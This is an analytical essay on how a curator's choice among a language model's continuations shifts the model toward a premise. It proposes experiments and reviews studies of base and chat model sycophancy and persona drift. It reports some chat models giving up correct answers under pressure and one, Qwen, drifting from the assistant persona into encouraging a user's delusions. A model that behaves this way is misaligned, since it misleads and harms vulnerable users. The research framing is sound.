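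The same experiment shows why the cause of drift can't be identified from the shape of a curve alone. Kowalyshyn and colleagues copied the model's internal activity from a grid context into a ring context. The model's predictions switched almost completely to the grid, favouring even grid links that had not appeared in the ring context. This suggests that the model had inferred something about the whole structure. But other results indicated that it also copied word pairs it had just seen, and the researchers concluded that the model was doing both.

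*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports more generally that language models violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. The figure of five passages is therefore mainly useful for comparison with measurements.

### What would make a session drift faster or slower

Curators can control several conditions that affect the rate of drift, including the length of the passages they keep. A longer passage usually contains more evidence about its author, so each choice has a larger effect. But picking the best of four passages supplies at most 0.92 bits of selection, regardless of their length. Over 1,000 words, ten choices of 100-word passages allow up to 9.2 bits, while two choices of 500-word passages allow only 1.8. Longer passages may therefore increase the drift per choice but reduce it per page.

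Drift builds up more slowly when passages repeat the same information. Three passages about beech leaves, seedlings and tree rings are better evidence that the author believes forests have memory than three versions of the same remark about leaves. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret α as a measure of this effect, since successive steps on their grid also provide overlapping information.

Strong redundancy could even stop the drift. A rule of thumb in statistics treats *N* observations with an equal correlation *r* between each pair as worth

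$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. At *r* = 0.25 this can never exceed 4, however many passages the curator keeps. In the illustration, the believer's probability would then stay below 97 percent, whereas under the power law it would eventually get as close to 100 percent as anyone liked. However, near-identical passages also encourage copying, so a redundant session might drift less in its premises and more in its wording.

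The strength of selection matters because most sessions will contain some passages that don't endorse the premise. If three of every ten kept passages don't endorse it, they cancel three of the seven that do, so the ten have the effect of four. Under ideal updating, the believer would then need about 12 kept passages instead of 5 to reach 99 percent. A curator who chooses from a larger batch has to accept fewer passages that don't endorse the premise.

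The opening prompt sets the starting probability. An essay that begins as a believer's memoir could start at 50 percent, and one that begins as an encyclopedia entry could start far below 1 percent. With α = 0.5, it takes 11 endorsing passages to reach the same level from 50 percent as it takes 69 to reach from 0.1 percent. The prompt also affects how far the drift can go, since some kinds of writer repeat their premises more often than others.

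The context window limits how many kept passages can count at once. A window of 8,000 tokens holds 40 passages of 200 tokens each. With α = 0.5, 40 endorsing passages would raise the believer's probability from one in a thousand to about 87 percent, and further ones would only replace those dropping out of the window. But the opening prompt and any early passages that did not endorse the premise would be among the first to drop out, so a cautious opening would no longer slow the drift.

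### Testing the candidates at every step

An experiment on drift must measure the model's output before the curator picks from it. A base model with downloadable weights would be best, because the researcher could see the probability of every token. The session could start from a short opening text and run for 30 rounds, each with four candidates of about 100 tokens. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed would keep the sampling settings from skewing the candidates.

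One measure would use fixed statements for and against the premise, written in pairs before the sessions begin. After each round, the software would add a statement to a copy of the context and record the probability the model gives it. It would then delete the copy, so that the statement never influences the session. For *K* pairs, the score after round *t* is

$$D_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log P(s_k^{+}\mid c_t)-\log P(s_k^{-}\mid c_t)\right]$$

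where *s*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>+</sup> is a statement for the premise, *s*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>−</sup> is its counterpart against it, and *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the context. The log-probability of a statement is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, as in the method of Imran and colleagues. The drift is *D*<sub>*t*</sub> − *D*<sub>0</sub>, the change since the start. Subtracting the starting score removes any fixed advantage that one statement has because it is shorter or uses commoner words.

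Suppose "Old trees carry the droughts of their youth" starts with a log-probability of −41.2 and its counterpart with −39.8. After twenty rounds, they are at −33.0 and −33.7. Both have become much more probable, since the text is now clearly about trees and drought. The difference between them has gone from −1.4 to +0.7, an increase of 2.1 nats, so the statement for the premise is now about 8 times more probable relative to its counterpart than it was at the start.

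Some of the statements should use words from the opening text, and others should avoid words the session is likely to repeat. If only the familiar wording becomes more probable, copying may be enough to explain the drift. To test the latent-author account, a third set should express other views a believer would probably hold, such as that botanists ignore inconvenient findings. The researcher would have to remove any of these statements whose content has come up in the session.

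Imran and colleagues warn that the probability of a sentence may be a poor measure of whatever guides a model's behaviour. A fixed statement may also fit badly after a passage that ends mid-scene. So the experiment should also count how often the model endorses the premise unprompted. The software could generate 50 fresh continuations at each of about nine points in a session, with more of the points near the start, and discard the continuations after scoring.

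This count corresponds directly to the definition of drift, but it is less precise. For a share near one half, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 continuations and about 7 with 200. A single session would therefore give a rough curve, and the comparison would need many sessions.

### Four kinds of session for each premise

Every premise would need sessions of four kinds, all starting from the same opening text and running to the same length:

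| Kind of session | What stays in the context | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring curator | The candidate most favourable to the premise | Drift when selection supports the premise |
| Opposing curator | The candidate least favourable to it | Whether selection can push the other way |
| Random keeping | One of the four candidates, picked by a random number | The model's own tendencies and the normal development of such a text |
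| Neutral text | Passages on an unrelated subject | The effect of a longer context and a more distant opening |

The difference between the favouring and the random sessions estimates the effect of selection, including any repetition that selection triggers. Human curators in both the favouring and the opposing sessions would probably also prefer coherent and vivid passages, so comparing these two groups would remove much of the influence of those shared preferences.

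The opposing sessions might drift less than the favouring ones, even if both curators selected equally strongly. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models changed their confidence roughly as Bayesian theory requires when evidence confirmed a claim, but not when the evidence contradicted the claim or was irrelevant to it.

The failure with irrelevant evidence is also why the test includes neutral text. If passages about the history of postage change the scores for statements about forests, some of the change in the other sessions probably comes from length alone. The same base model should generate the neutral text, without selection, so that the text has the same machine-written style as the rest. To test whether a reset removes the drift, researchers could add sessions that the curator resets partway through.

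### Using the candidates that the curator rejected

Loom already saves much of the data needed to measure drift, because the candidates a curator rejected can remain in the tree beside the one they kept. At each step, the full set of candidates shows what the model was producing and which one the curator chose.

If one of four siblings endorses the premise and the curator keeps that sibling, the model's share is 25 percent and the curator's is 100, a gap of 75 points. Twenty rounds later, three of the four may endorse the premise, and the curator again keeps one that does. The model's share has then risen by 50 points, and the gap has shrunk to 25. Averaged over many rounds and sessions, the gap measures selection, and the change in the model's share measures drift.

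The model's share must include the kept sibling. Counting only the rejected siblings would make the model seem less favourable to the premise than it is, because the curator has removed a passage that endorses it. Deleted branches would distort the result for the same reason. Anything else that enters the context could affect the predictions, so the researcher would also need to log any text the curator typed and any changes to the "hidden memory", a feature that socketteer lists in *loom*, the public code for the GPT-3 version of the tool.

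Four siblings are too few to measure one step precisely, but ten neighbouring steps together provide 40. Curators who have kept their old trees may already have enough material for a first test. This test would lack random and opposing sessions for comparison, so it could detect drift but not show that selection caused it.

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) provides a public record of people accepting and rejecting suggestions. It covers 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories or argumentative essays with GPT-3, which had received no further training for the task. Writers could ask for five suggestions at a time, and the log records whether they took one or dismissed them all. GPT-3's sentences in the finished texts had a slightly more diverse vocabulary (a score of 0.876) than its suggestions as a whole (0.868). The writers' choices may have caused this difference, although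 nobody had asked them to select for vocabulary.

These sessions are poorly suited to measuring drift because they averaged only 418 words and about 12 requests for suggestions, and the writers typed 73 percent of the text themselves. The 615 argumentative essays could still show how strongly ordinary writers favour suggestions that agree with them, which would help researchers choose a realistic strength of selection. Lee and colleagues found that the amount of collaboration varied much more between writers than between writing prompts, so the results of an experiment with only one or two human curators could reflect those curators' habits rather than a general pattern.

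### How many sessions it would take

The experiment needs many premises, including conventional, disputed and very unusual ones, and several runs of each, because a thousand sessions about the memory of forests would mostly give information about that one premise. Forty premises, four kinds of session and five runs of each combination would make 800 sessions. At the lengths suggested above, the sessions would require about 8 million generated tokens, and the fresh continuations used for measurement would require another 36 million.

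There would be 360,000 fresh continuations to score, too many for people to read, so a classifier would have to score them, with human readers checking a sample without knowing which kind of session each passage came from. An automated curator could also make the choices in most sessions, but it should use a different classifier from the one that measures the drift. Otherwise, any odd phrase that the classifier wrongly labeled as endorsement would influence both the selection and the result.

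Some sessions should still have human curators, because an automated curator can't be persuaded by what it reads. A session of thirty rounds with four candidates each comes to about 9,000 words, which takes a little over half an hour to read. All 400 favouring and opposing sessions would take about 240 hours, so people could curate a subset. Asking them for their views on the premise before and after each session would show whether those views had changed along with the text.

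To estimate the rate, the researcher could fit the share of endorsing continuations with the curve that Kowalyshyn and colleagues used for their graphs:

$$m(N)=m_0+(q-m_0)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha})}}$$

Here *N* is the number of kept passages that endorse the premise, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the share before any drift, and *q* is the level at which the share stops rising. Several combinations of *b*, γ and α can fit a few noisy points almost equally well. In one of the fits by Kowalyshyn and colleagues, the estimate of the starting log-odds reached the limit they had set. Ten rounds might not be enough to distinguish a slow drift from one that had nearly finished.

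A more demanding test would be to fit the curve to the first 20 rounds and predict the last 10. The correlation of 0.98 does not show whether the curve can make such a forecast. The researcher should run the test on individual sessions as well as on the average, since the average could be predictable even if when any one session tips is not.

Selection would be the likely cause if the favouring and opposing sessions moved apart while the random ones stayed between them. If all three moved in the same direction by similar amounts, the model's own tendencies or the usual course of such texts would be a better explanation. If what the model offers were no different in the favouring sessions than in the random ones, selection would have caused no measurable drift.

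## Do base models drift differently from chat models?

Many of the experiments closest to a curated session, including Bigelow and colleagues' work on personas, used chat models. Two differences affect how far their results apply to base models. An essay written in a loom is a single unlabelled document, whereas a chat consists of labelled turns. Developers have also trained chat models to write one of the speakers, the assistant, so that speaker's character is already in the weights when the conversation begins.

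### One voice or two

Suppose the context contains the sentence "The old trees have passed something on." In a base-model session, this is part of the essay the model is continuing, so it is evidence about the writer whose next sentence the model has to predict. In a chat session, markers that the user doesn't see label the sentence as the user's, and the model predicts the reply of another speaker, the assistant, who could agree, ask for evidence or bring up soil and shade. The sentence shows what the user believes, but it affects the reply only through what the model has learned about how an assistant answers such a person.

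Standard chat training corrects the model only on the assistant's words and treats the user's words as context. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested whether this keeps the assistant's character within the assistant's turns. Chat models predicted the result of a coin flip in the user's turn, where one side led to a harmless task and the other to a harmful one. The models leaned toward the harmless side, whereas a neutral predictor would favor neither. Further training on the assistant's turns alone weakened this tendency and sometimes reversed it. What a model learns about the assistant therefore also affects how it predicts users.

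The labels still affect the network's internal activity. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared how a chat model, mainly Qwen 3.5 9B, represents the user's and the assistant's perspectives on the same dialogue. Adding the resulting pattern of internal activity made the model's output more like a user's.

Speaker labels and chat training don't always occur together. A curator can have a base model write a debate with a name before each speech, and the thesis may then belong to only one speaker. A chat model can write a long essay in a single voice within the assistant's turn.

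### Does a base model agree with a user?

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, started a dispute about this question. In a typical prompt, a researcher called Alice introduces herself, rejects a claim about her field and asks an assistant whether it agrees with the claim. Larger models more often chose the answer that matched the user's view. This was true even of models with no training on human feedback, so the tendency seemed to come from pretraining.

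In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the researcher nostalgebraist (2023) found this startling because nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares Alice's opinions, so a well-calibrated base model should be unsure. On the questions about language research, OpenAI's base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user only 53.7 and 53.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent is neutral. A commenter reported 56.7 percent for gpt-4-base. Two OpenAI models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, tended to agree with the user.

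One of the original researchers suggested the two analyses used different statistics, but the results barely changed when nostalgebraist recalculated them with the other statistic. Using the original wording for the end of the prompt also made little difference. Another commenter thought the answer would depend on the training data and the prompt, since people mostly agree with each other on some websites and mostly argue on others.

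Newer base models fall between these results. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of their training, using questions from the same collection. The base models agreed with the user 71 to 72 percent of the time, and the finished chat models agreed 92 to 94 percent of the time.

The figures are not directly comparable with nostalgebraist's, because Yang and colleagues also asked about politics and philosophy and discarded answers that took no clear side. Recent base models may also have seen instruction data late in pretraining, which could make them more agreeable. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 began to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens of pretraining.

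This dispute matters less for a curated essay, because these tests measure whether a second speaker agrees with the first. An essay has only one speaker, and people usually agree with what they wrote earlier. A base model could therefore score 50 percent with Alice and still continue a believer's essay from the believer's point of view.

### Opinions in the context and objections from the user

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to released chat models, on multiple-choice questions, sometimes placing a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Since each answer was a single letter, they could measure how far the sentence moved the log-odds of the named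 option and how far ahead the model's own answer was without it.

All the base models already gave some sources more weight than others. An opinion from an expert or the user raised the log-odds of the named option by about 1 more than a sentence that only mentioned the option, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the released chat versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the log-odds difference was between 2 and 4. In the Llama family, it was about the same as in the base model.

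The bare mention had between half and all of the effect of the expert's opinion, so much of the influence was closer to copying words than to persuasion.

Chat training had a larger effect on whether models kept their answers when challenged. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", three of the four base models mostly kept their correct answers. The fourth stopped answering with a letter, so its results don't count. Released chat models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had held most firmly. If the reply named another answer, the chat models switched to it in 61 to 100 percent of cases.

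Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When a user disputed correct answers to factual questions, the base models abandoned 59 to 78 percent of them, compared with 43 to 68 percent for the chat models. But the user's rebuttals grew stronger in four steps, ending with reasons and citations.

Both studies included the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It seldom changed its answer after a bare objection, switched about half the time when the user named another answer, and changed 59 percent of its correct answers in the test with fuller rebuttals. This suggests that a base model responds more to the claims and reasons in its context than to the objection itself. However, the studies scored answers differently, and base models often produce malformed replies in such tests.

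Another of Yang and colleagues' tests comes closer to a curator's framing. It uses 3,777 statements that contain an assumption, and a second model judges whether each reply accepts or challenges the assumption. The base models accepted most of the assumptions even before any assistant training, and later training changed this little in most model families. But emotional validation of the user rose sharply once developers had trained the models on example conversations.

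### A lower starting point with the same destination

Chat training might make a kind of writer less probable at the start, or it might damage the model's ability to imitate that writer. The first would only delay drift, while the second could limit how far it goes. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to distinguish the two by fitting a formula to models' responses as examples accumulated. After *n* examples of a behaviour, the probability of another one is

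$$p(n)=\frac{\rho^{+}(P^{+})^{Kn+1}+\rho^{-}(P^{-})^{Kn+1}}{\rho^{+}(P^{+})^{Kn}+\rho^{-}(P^{-})^{Kn}}$$

Here ρ<sup>+</sup> is the starting probability of the behaviour and ρ<sup>−</sup> that of its alternative. *P*<sup>+</sup> and *P*<sup>−</sup> are the probabilities of such an example under each of them, and *K* measures how much the model learns from one example. The formula implies that the odds of the behaviour after *n* examples are

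$$\frac{\rho^{+}}{\rho^{-}}\left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{Kn}$$

If training lowers only ρ<sup>+</sup>, the model needs more examples but eventually reaches the same level.

Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its chat version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using lists of examples long enough to nearly fill the context window. The tests included three sets of personality questions with two possible answers and one set of harmful requests. Chat training lowered the starting probability of the unwanted behaviour on all four sets, but with enough examples, the fitted probability levelled off near its maximum in both versions.

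The forest illustration shows how long such a delay might be. If chat training lowered the believer's starting probability from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the log-odds would fall by 4.7. Each endorsing passage adds 1.39 under ideal updating, so it would take between three and four more passages to make up the difference. If later passages count for less, the delay is much longer. With α = 0.5, reaching 99 percent would take 69 passages instead of 24.

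This is the most direct comparison available between a base model and its chat version as examples accumulate. However, it covers only one pair of models, and it uses separate examples of a behaviour rather than a continuous essay. The formula also treats all the examples as identical, and three formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted real models about as well. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that the models follow Bayes' rule.

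Chat training might also do more than lower a behaviour's starting probability. In small models trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial data, light fine-tuning on one source mainly changed the starting probabilities, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed how well the models predicted every source. Llama may have kept most of its knowledge of these behaviours, but other chat models may have lost more.

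### How much a chat model's answers can shift

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurements of how chat models drift over a session, in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked each model for its position, gave it a long task, then asked again with the whole task still in context. In one task, two models debated opposite sides of a question. In another, one model tried to change the other's position. Both tasks ran for ten rounds and covered moral dilemmas and questions about safety.

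The questions in the other two tasks were about politics. The models either read long texts by political and historical figures, up to 80,000 words, or researched the topics on the web. The next table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed. The persuasion column is for attempts that relied on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
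| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Debate and persuasion can't be compared directly with reading and research, because the questions were different. The figures may also include some answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question twice. But research changed fewer positions than reading in every model, and Geng and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Research tools tend to keep short excerpts and summaries, while reading fills the context with one writer's sustained argument. A curated essay is more like the reading material than the research excerpts.

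When presented with factual arguments, GPT-5 changed almost three times as many positions as Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude often refused the safety questions, which tended to convince its opponent that the request was harmful. How much an assistant's trained character resists a user therefore depends on the model.

More context did not always change the models more. During persuasion, their stated positions moved in the early rounds and then mostly settled, but their actions, such as which tool they chose for a related task, kept changing as the conversation went on. When the models read conservative texts, their stated positions shifted more as the reading grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Progressive texts usually shifted them early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they had less room to move in that direction.

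Geng and colleagues also removed the sentences most relevant to each political question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its positions after reading the full conservative texts and 83 to 90 percent after reading them with up to 200 sentences removed. DeepSeek V3.1 showed no consistent pattern. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes mainly from the text's broader framing rather than from specific facts about the question.

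This is roughly what we would expect if the models infer a latent author, since a writer's general outlook is evidence of their views on gun control even if they never mention guns. But the researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, so relevant arguments that were worded differently could have survived. None of the models was a base model.

### When the assistant becomes someone else

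A chat model can become a more agreeable assistant that adopts the user's framing, or it can stop behaving like the assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the second change in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and while it answered as itself. They used the average difference in activity between the assistant and the characters to measure how assistant-like the model was at any moment.

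The researchers then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding and writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen started with cautious answers about its own nature and ended up encouraging a user's delusions, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried.

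When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with the same user messages but kept the internal measure from falling below its usual range, Qwen remained cautious. This suggests that the change this measure tracks helped cause Qwen's behaviour in the original conversation.

The most recent user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. In another test, Qwen started out playing a criminal, and a series of requests for practical explanations gradually returned it to the assistant role. A chat model's character therefore seems to depend largely on the current request, and ordinary requests can return the model to the assistant role.

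Suppose such a pull removes half of any shift in an assistant's log-odds before each new message, and each message that endorses the forest premise adds 1.39. The total shift can then never exceed 2.77. The believer's probability would level off at 1.6 percent if it started at 0.1 percent, and at 64 percent if it started at 10 percent. In a base-model session under ideal updating, it would pass 99 percent from either starting point within nine endorsing passages.

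The figure of one half is invented, and the scale measures distance from the assistant, not agreement with a user. Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. Arora and colleagues found that the effect of examples did accumulate in a chat model, at least when each example came with a response. The pull may therefore weaken when the context contains many replies that are out of character for the assistant.

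Lu and colleagues found traces of the same scale in base models. They extracted it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base versions toward the assistant's end. When completing openings like "My job is to", the steered models described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant more often, and religious callings less often. The assistant seems to be built partly from kinds of people the base model could already imitate. But nothing in a base model makes the assistant's end of the scale the default, so a base model continuing a mystic's essay has no particular tendency to drift toward writing like a consultant.

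### What is peculiar to base models

Chat models can drift this way too. They change their output to fit the context, and they can take up a persona from examples or a political outlook from a long text. A user can also curate a chat model's output by regenerating a reply until they like it and then continuing the conversation. The reply they keep is labeled as the assistant's, so later replies have to be consistent with an assistant who said it.

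The labels therefore give some protection against a user's claims, but little against the user's choice of which replies to keep. If a user asserts that forests remember, the model can attribute the belief to the user. But if the user discards three sceptical replies and keeps a fourth that isn't sceptical, the context has no record that the assistant ever expressed doubt.

Chat training probably makes this kind of selection harder. Yao and colleagues found that chat training multiplied the lead of a model's preferred answer by a factor of 2 to 20, and that the released models usually gave that answer a probability of 0.89 or more. If the models' prose is equally predictable, regenerated replies will differ less from each other and leave the user less to choose from. That would slow the drift, but it wouldn't help a user whose framing the assistant already preferred.

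Unlike a chat session, a base-model session produces a document with a single voice. That voice has no trained-in character to return to, so the curator's framing becomes the writer's outlook. A base model's steadiness against objections that come without reasons doesn't prevent this, because a curator who dislikes a passage deletes it instead of objecting to it.

It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the labels and how much from the training. Yao and colleagues ran base models in a chat format and chat models in a plain one, and the format neither created nor removed the behaviours they were studying. This suggests that the difference comes from the training, but their models were answering multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to long sessions.

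For prose, a researcher could take twenty passages about forests that a curator kept and give them to the base and chat versions of the same model in three forms: as one essay, as the model's own turns in a dialogue, and as another speaker's turns. The researcher could use paired statements for and against the passages' premise to measure how far each version had moved toward it. If both versions moved a long way with the essay but only a little when the passages were another speaker's turns, who the passages are attributed to would matter more than chat training. If the chat version moved less in all three forms, chat training would account for most of the resistance.

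## Does resetting or varying the context interrupt the drift?

A base model's predictions depend only on its weights and its context, and a session doesn't change the weights. If the software stores nothing between sessions, restarting with only the original opening gives the same probabilities as before. In the forest illustration, four endorsing passages raised the believer's probability from 10 to 97 percent. Deleting them lowers it to 10 percent again and reduces the share of candidates that endorse the premise from 78 to 26 percent.

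A full reset interrupts the drift because of how the model works, so this doesn't need an experiment. But a reset may not restore the original conditions if the writing tool adds stored notes to every context, as the GPT-3 version of Loom does with its hidden memory, or if the company hosting the model replaces it between sessions. More often, a reset is incomplete because the curator puts some of the old text back to avoid losing an afternoon's work.

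### What a curator carries into the new context

Seed text is text that a curator places in a new context to start it off. In the illustration, its effect depends on how many endorsing passages it contains and how many others:

| Text after the original opening | Probability of the believer | Chance that the next candidate endorses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a clean reset) | 10% | 26% |
| One of the four endorsing passages | 31% | 38% |
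| Two of them | 64% | 58% |
| All four | 97% | 78% |
| All four and two non-endorsing passages | 64% | 58% |

Carrying over half of the passages preserves more than half of the increase, 54 of 87 percentage points. A partial reset is even less effective if later passages count for less than earlier ones. With α = 0.5, it took 24 endorsing passages to bring the believer to 99 percent. If a curator deletes 18 of them, three quarters of the text, the believer is still at 77 percent.

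A summary is shorter and repeats less of the old wording, so it should reduce copying. *The Compleat Cybornaut* mentions periodic summaries, probably written by another instance of the model, as a way to continue when a session outgrows the context window. But a summary can preserve the premise in a single sentence. "This essay shows how forests remember droughts" suggests that the author is a believer, while "this essay asks whether a tree's response to drought deserves to be called memory" could introduce an essay by a believer or a sceptic. If believers were 16 times as likely as sceptics to write the first sentence, that sentence alone would bring the probability that the author is a believer back to 64 percent.

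Some curators also keep a library of earlier outputs. Janus describes relying heavily on a growing collection of them as prompts for new work, and *Cyborgism* lists reusable contexts among a model's advantages, since people can't save a productive state of mind. Each reuse is another round of selection, because the curator fills the library with the passages they liked best. If a curator opened each new session with one more favourite endorsing passage than the last, successive sessions would start with the believer at 10, 31, 64 and 88 percent. The drift would continue across sessions even though each one began with a fresh context.

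Even a new prompt without old text can bring back the framing. *The Compleat Cybornaut* warns that people reveal information through the word choice and cadence of their prompts, often in ways that are hard to notice or avoid. A curator who first wrote "How do trees respond to drought?" might write "What do old trees know about drought?" a month later. If the word "know" raised the believer's starting probability from 10 to 50 percent, its effect would equal that of about 1.6 endorsing passages. A prompt that a model wrote from a neutral description might reveal less, provided the curator didn't then choose among several versions.

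### Removing text or telling the model to ignore it

Nobody seems to have tested resets in a curated base-model session, but *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) reports a close equivalent with chat models. A user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, for instance that toads and frogs are different species. Shnaidman then tried several ways of undoing the influence and compared the probability of the wrong answer with its probability in a clean context. The experiment used seven models with up to 14 billion parameters and 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, one on common misconceptions and one on harder academic subjects, giving 14 pairs of model and benchmark.

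A pair counted as restored only if it met five conditions. One was that the average probability of the wrong answer was within 2.5 percentage points of its clean value.

| What was done after the pressure | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore the earlier claims | 2 |
| The user admitted having been wrong | 2 |
| A system message warned that the claims might be incorrect | 2 |
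| The model had to check its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts of the task replaced it | 12 |
| Deletion or truncation removed all of the pressure | 14 |

Instructions therefore worked much less reliably than changes to the text, though the strict test doesn't count some partial successes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the wrong answer to questions about misconceptions had an average probability of 10 percent in a clean context, 93 percent after the pressure and 11 percent after the request to ignore it. On the harder questions, the wrong answer still had a probability of 34 percent after the same request, compared with 8 percent in a clean context. The perfect score for deletion isn't surprising, since the model then sees little more than the original question.

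After partial deletion, a small remnant of the old text kept a large share of its effect, as in the arithmetic above. In five of the pairs that had recovered worst, the wrong answer was 46 percentage points above its clean value with the full history. Removing the most insistent message reduced this gap to 41 points, and removing the moderately insistent ones as well reduced it to 28. The gap fell to about zero only when all the pressure was gone.

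Shnaidman also checked whether length or repetition of the wrong answer could be responsible. Neutral conversations had almost no effect, and contexts that mentioned the wrong answer had a smaller effect when no user argued for it. However, the histories also contained the models' own replies, in which they often gave in, so the experiment can't separate the user's influence from a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. This matters less for a curated session, because almost all of the text is the model's own.

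### Reminders and the claim that drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about interventions that leave the old text in place, though they studied a different kind of drift from the one in curated sessions. They measured how far a model's predictions departed from those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as the standard for sticking to the user's goal. At each turn, they computed the KL divergence *D<sub>t</sub>* of the tested model's next-token distribution from GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B Instruct.

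In one task, each model had eight turns in which to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while new instructions asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the other, the models played customers with fixed goals in τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations about shopping and flights. The divergence fluctuated in both tasks but did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium, a level the divergence returns to after a disturbance.

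They tested this by fitting a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\text{noise}$$

A negative *b* means that the divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, and the fitted equilibrium is −*a*/*b*. In the runs without reminders, *b* was −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 70B and −1.43 for Llama 8B. But independent random values around a fixed average also give a *b* of about −1, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. The negative values of *b* are therefore consistent with a steady level, but they don't show that anything pulls the divergence back to it.

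In the τ-bench conversations, Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7. This reduced average divergence by 7.5 percent in Llama 8B, 6.5 percent in Qwen and 11.8 percent in Llama 70B. A judge model's ratings of how well replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose by roughly half to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The paper also mentions reductions in divergence of up to 30 percent, which don't match these averages. The fitted equilibrium improved in Llama 8B, falling from 20.4 to 17.6, but worsened in Llama 70B, rising from 14.8 to 15.7.

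The choice of reference model is a more basic problem for a curator. GPT-4.1, the reference, was given the same conversation as the tested model. If that conversation had shifted both models' predictions toward the same premise, the divergence between them could have stayed flat. Stable divergence therefore doesn't imply that a model's candidates have stopped moving toward someone's framing.

A reminder also works differently in a base model. A chat model has learned to act on a restated goal, but to a base model, "remember to stay neutral about whether forests have memories" is another sentence in the document. It could come from an editor's note, a writing exercise or the diary of someone who struggles to stay neutral, and the model would continue each one differently. If the goal at the top of the session already contains the curator's premise, restating it adds more evidence that a believer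 is writing the text.

### How much work a reset loses

A clean reset removes useful text along with the framing. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real conversations between people and chat models, including some about creative writing. They had four models answer each request with the full conversation or with various parts of it, and GPT-5 judged the answers. Deleting everything before the current request made the answers substantially worse. But replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the latest exchange, often worked as well as keeping the full conversation, or better.

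Huang and colleagues also describe "context pollution", in which mistakes or stylistic habits in earlier replies spread to later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of data analysis and later asked for code that used another. The model carried over a setting that was wrong for the new method when the earlier reply was in its context, but wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

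Other experiments found larger benefits from removing replies. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 48 mathematics problems in pieces, one per turn. Removing the model's replies but keeping the user's messages raised the success rate from 69 to 90 percent in GPT-4o-mini and from 6 to 35 percent in Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout also improved, but the gain could be due to chance. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) found that a rebuilt context outperformed the full history in 33 of 36 comparisons on similar tasks, by 15.9 percentage points on average.

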